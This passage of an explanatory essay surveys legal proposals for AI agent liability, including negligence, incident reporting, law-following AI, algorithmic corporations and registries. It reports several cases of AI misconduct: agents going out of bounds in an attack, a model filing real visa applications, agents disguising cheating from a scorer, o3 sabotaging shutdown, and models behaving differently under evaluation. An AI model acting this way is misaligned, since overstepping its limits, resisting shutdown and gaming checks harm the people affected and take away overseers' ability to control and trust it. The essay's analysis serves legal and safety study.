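Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that AI companies slow down together, with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senator Hawley described the companies' request as an antitrust exemption, which would let competitors cooperate but would not stop victims from suing. Bessent was therefore partly answering a request that Amodei may not have made. His complaint fits OpenAI somewhat better, which, Bracken notes, had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

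Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. Liability and regulation can coexist, as they do for drivers, who need a license and can still be sued for a crash.

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out the main considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation, and they point in different directions for AI agents. Lawsuits have an advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, as AI developers clearly do. They also cost little when nothing goes wrong. Regulation has an advantage when the company responsible couldn't pay for the harm or would likely escape being sued. Victims can't sue over an intrusion that nobody has noticed, and one by an Anthropic model went unnoticed for months.

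The state laws provide some support for Sacks. Legislators had to guess in 2025 what a serious AI incident would look like, and they mostly described mass casualties. The incidents that followed were break-ins, false identities and a fake police tip. A negligence claim doesn't depend on such a list, so a court can consider harms that no legislator thought of.

Still, compensation can't make copied data private again, and no court will help anyone after a catastrophe on the scale that worries Amodei. A judge can sometimes order a company to stop before harm occurs, as the group that sued OpenAI in September requested, but only if someone outside the company knows about the danger. Bessent's argument also assumes that victims can win, which is doubtful when their losses are purely financial or no one was careless. Without something like the strict-liability bills, the threat of a lawsuit is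 weaker than he suggests.

### The White House asks for incident reports

Within a month of Bessent's testimony, the administration was also demanding information before any lawsuit. Its September plan for overseeing powerful models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Then Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a real State Department website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form, which failed to load.

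On October 9, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Stanciuc reports that the group warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the group called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement. Fischer and Presta write that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

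A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which defines a "control incident" in a way that fits these events far better than the state laws do. A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set or the means of human oversight. Nobody has to be hurt, and the limits can be implicit. An action directed by an attacker, for example through prompt injection, doesn't count as uninstructed, so the definition separates self-directed conduct from misuse. It easily covers the visa applications and the Hugging Face attack.

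The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agents' probing of OpenAI's network in June would have been at least a near miss. But the practices, which contain the broadest official definition of an AI incident in the United States, are voluntary.

Lawsuits could also make companies less willing to report. Hoefer observes that a candid report may reveal when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew, which is information a plaintiff needs. Congress addressed a similar problem with plane crashes by barring people who sue for damages from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. They can generally still use the facts the investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would let a victim obtain the agent's logs while protecting the developer's own analysis of what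 went wrong.

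## Legal duties addressed to the AI system itself

Negligence law, product rules and reporting duties all apply to people and companies. Some legal scholars would also impose duties on AI agents themselves. An agent that broke into a server would then itself have broken the law, even though it couldn't own anything or sue anyone.

An AI agent can't currently break the law, because the law imposes duties only on persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) says that telling AI systems to follow the law is therefore a bit like telling cows to follow it.

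### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the proposal. It argues that agents should refuse to act illegally for the people they serve, at least where the stakes are high, and that the law should require people to build them that way. It mainly concerns future agents that can do anything an expert human can do at a computer.

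They worry most about what they call an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and treats the law only as a source of risk, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could ruin the trip. A henchman would break the law when the benefit to its user outweighed the likely punishment. Human accomplices sometimes refuse out of conscience or betray the boss for a lighter sentence, but an AI henchman might do neither.

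Legal persons normally have both rights and duties, though a young child has rights and very few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the reverse for AI agents, which would be "legal actors" with duties and no rights. They would treat an agent differently from an ordinary tool because an agent can read a law, work out whether an action would break it, and adjust its behavior. They argue that if a knife could sense a murder attempt and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

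Many offences require a mental state, but the law could drop that requirement for AI. An AI agent would then break a fraud rule if it made a false statement to get someone's property and a reasonable person in its position would have expected the harm.

Some laws already apply a human standard to AI conduct without placing any duty on the AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Kolt calls agents "de facto" subjects of law because, in practice, their actions either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

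### Training and testing for obedience

Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary now that language models can read statutes and court decisions. They propose that developers instead train agents to obey the law in general, and that the agents look up the relevant rules or consult a lawyer in hard cases. Developers have taken some steps in this direction. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes an instruction to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic has a similar document for Claude, but Kolt notes that it does not list obeying the law among its "hard constraints".

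O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a company's own values because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. They don't expect perfect obedience to every law, since avoiding murder matters far more than avoiding jaywalking. When the law is unclear, an agent might predict what a court would decide, but it should not assume that it could bribe the judge or hide evidence. They also admit that in a dictatorship, an agent that rigorously follows the law could become a tool of repression.

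In the July attack on Hugging Face, some of the agents noted that they were out of bounds and carried on, which suggests that recognizing a legal problem is easier than acting on it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods can't guarantee obedience, so they would require an agent to reach a minimum score on a test of legal compliance before doing some sensitive jobs.

They are most confident about requiring this test in government. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because that law applies only to a "person" and the state may be immune. A legislature could keep untested agents out of such jobs and declare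 their official decisions void.

The test may not be reliable. Kolt warns that AI agents often detect evaluations and behave differently during them. A good score would then be weak evidence of how the agent behaves in actual use. The test could still exclude some dangerous agents, since the July agents misbehaved during an evaluation.

### Who would pay

An AI agent with legal duties but no money can't compensate anyone, so a person or company would still have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues list several possible rules without choosing between them. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care to make its agents law-following, or a deployer might be strictly liable if the agents it deployed were not. Someone who knowingly used a henchman could also be liable.

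If AI agents had legal duties, breaching one would also count as the wrong that vicarious liability requires. But a court or legislature could get around that requirement without new duties by judging the agent's act as if a human employee had done it. The better reason for the duties is that they would give developers and testers a standard to work toward before anyone is harmed.

### Which AI did it?

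*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI systems should bear penalties themselves, and that penalizing people isn't enough because even a careful user often can't predict or supervise what an agent does. If a Walmart employee murders several people, the law may hold Walmart liable for poor supervision, but it also punishes the employee, who could have prevented the deaths most easily.

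A penalty has to reach the right target to deter misconduct. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whose neighbors blame Anna whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either one prospers, punishing only one of them also fails, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes. To deter them, a court would need to know whether the twins had separate goals or a shared one.

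AI agents make this much harder. In another of the paper's stories, a user asks Claude to fix a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small, cheap agents to inspect nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which AI approved the connection.

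Copies of one model may share a goal or compete with each other, and agents built on different models may work as a unit. A developer can also replace an agent's weights, instructions and memory until little of the original remains. In the July attack, about 700 agents running on two models shared what they learned, so a court could plausibly count one offender, two or 700.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty could affect.

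### A company run by AI agents

The paper proposes to avoid the counting problem by creating an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Agents would act for it with a digital key, and the agent holding the main key could give others narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Any action that carried a valid key would be the A-corp's, no matter which copy took it.

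A public registry would list each A-corp with its owners and keys, which would provide thin identification. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identification to follow from the A-corp's need for money. Agents need computing power to pursue any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would have a reason to share control only with agents whose goals matched their own. An A-corp that chose badly would waste its money and fail. Over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like one agent with consistent goals, and a fine would make those goals harder to achieve.

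### Would a penalty change what an agent does?

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent has stable goals, expects the penalty, and would bear it. Suppose an agent runs an online shop through an A-corp that has $50,000. A false advertisement would bring in an extra $4,000, but the agent expects a 20 percent chance of a $30,000 fine. The expected fine is $6,000, which is more than the advertisement would bring in, so the agent has a financial reason not to run it.

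If the agent estimates the chance at 10 percent, the expected fine falls to $3,000 and lying is profitable. Lying is also profitable if the chance is still 20 percent but the A-corp has only $15,000 to lose, because the expected loss is again $3,000. If the agent's only goal is to meet this week's sales target, the fine may not affect its choice.

Current agents have fairly stable goals within a task. The agent that Gervais and Nay tested never switched to a different goal in 50 trials. Goals are less stable between tasks. One copy of a model might be trying to book a flight to Istanbul while another, with different instructions, is trying to book one to Copenhagen. A penalty may also come after the run responsible has ended. When Anthropic discovered the intrusion that had gone unnoticed for about seven months, that run was long over, so a penalty would have fallen on later runs with other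 tasks. Anthropic could retrain the model in response, but then the penalty would be influencing Anthropic's decisions.

There is better evidence that agents respond to penalties they expect. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models adjust their choices as the legal payoffs change. The July agents likewise held back flags they expected the scorer to reject, but they used the time to look for ways to disguise the cheating. This suggests that penalties without good detection could make agents more secretive instead of more law-abiding. It doesn't refute deterrence, since human offenders hide evidence too.

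The premise that an agent would bear the penalty is the weakest. Today's agents have no money of their own, and a court can't imprison them. Shutdown might matter to some of them. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the instructions said that this was the only copy and it would never run again. Deleting every copy might therefore be a stronger threat than deleting one of many, but it would also take the model away from every user who had done nothing wrong. Either penalty would be hard to carry out if the model tried to sabotage it. o3 resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", so its resistance may have depended partly on wording.

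An A-corp would give agents money they could lose, but that money would ultimately belong to the company's human owners. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take the profits as dividends instead of letting the agents spend them on their own goals. A fine would then mostly hurt the owner, as it does under ordinary company liability.

Kolt has further doubts about penalizing AI. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. People may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and the agents' motives may be so unlike human ones that threats don't work. Kolt sees advantages in agents that treat the law as binding even when nobody enforces it, partly because they might follow a law's purpose as well as its wording. But Kolt calls building such an agent "a tall order".

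For now, penalties seem much better suited to developers and deployers, which have lasting goals and bank accounts and follow court rulings. This could change if agents run for years with their own budgets.

### Artificial persons as a shield

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against the idea in *Of, for, and by the people*, published the same year. They warned that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and that such persons might violate others' rights without anyone being able to hold them to account.

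Something similar happened when the International Tin Council, an international organization that governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that creditors could not recover the debts from the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

An A-corp could have the same effect. Suppose the software company had run its debt-collection agent through an A-corp holding $5,000. The builder, who lost a $60,000 job, could sue the A-corp without proving that any human had been careless, but could recover only $5,000 from it. Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favor limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They point out that courts can already hold owners liable if they underfunded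 a company or were careless themselves, and they would accept wider liability if experience showed it was needed. Compulsory insurance would address more of the objection.

The shield argument has little force against *Law-Following AI*, because a victim could still sue the people behind an agent that had duties but no assets. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Diamantis himself as a co-author.

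Other critics see no need for a new legal category. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that AI agents are tools, that users should answer for what their agents do, and that judges should adapt agency law case by case. It makes an exception for an agent that "wildly violates" the scope of its job, such as by kidnapping an airline executive's son to get a plane ticket. Many of the worst cases of self-directed harm would presumably fall under this exception, for which the essay says only that either the user or the developer might be liable, depending on the facts.

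### States that rule out AI personhood

Several US states have already passed laws against AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that Tennessee has since joined them, and counts similar legislation in 12 states since 2022. Some sponsors give religious reasons. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* also reports a concern that companies could use AI personhood to evade responsibility.

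Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go further than a ban on AI personhood. According to AI Frontiers, they declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and bar AI from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for a harm. The bar on responsibility would probably prevent a state from giving agents duties without rights, which a ban on personhood alone would not clearly do. It would also stop companies from blaming their agents, much as California's AB 316 does.

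The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question permanently. That seems overstated, since a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. The laws may also leave some room for A-corps. Arbel and colleagues note that Tennessee, like Wyoming, already recognizes certain organizations governed by software. Tennessee might therefore refuse to treat an AI agent as a person but still recognize an organization the agent runs.

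### Registering agents without making them persons

A car has a license plate but can't own a garage. An agent could likewise have a registration number without being a legal person, and so could several other parts of these proposals go ahead without personhood:

| Measure | Does it need a legal person besides the humans and companies already involved? |
|---|---|
| A registration number for each agent | No |
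| A named human or company responsible for the agent | No |
| Spending limits that a seller can check | No |
| Suspension or shutdown | No |
| A legal duty to obey the law | No, according to O'Keefe and colleagues |
| Separate assets to pay fines and compensation | Yes, either the agent or an entity such as an A-corp |
| Contracts and lawsuits in the agent's own name | Yes, either the agent or an entity such as an A-corp |

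*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person. The paper explains that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A registry could name a responsible company in advance, as Britain's law does for self-driving cars.

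A registry helps only if someone checks it. Arbel and colleagues would require businesses to verify an agent's credentials before dealing with it, as banks verify new customers. This would work fairly well for agents that order flour or send invoices, because a business can refuse to deal with unregistered agents. It would not stop an agent that breaks in with a stolen password, because the victim has no chance to refuse.
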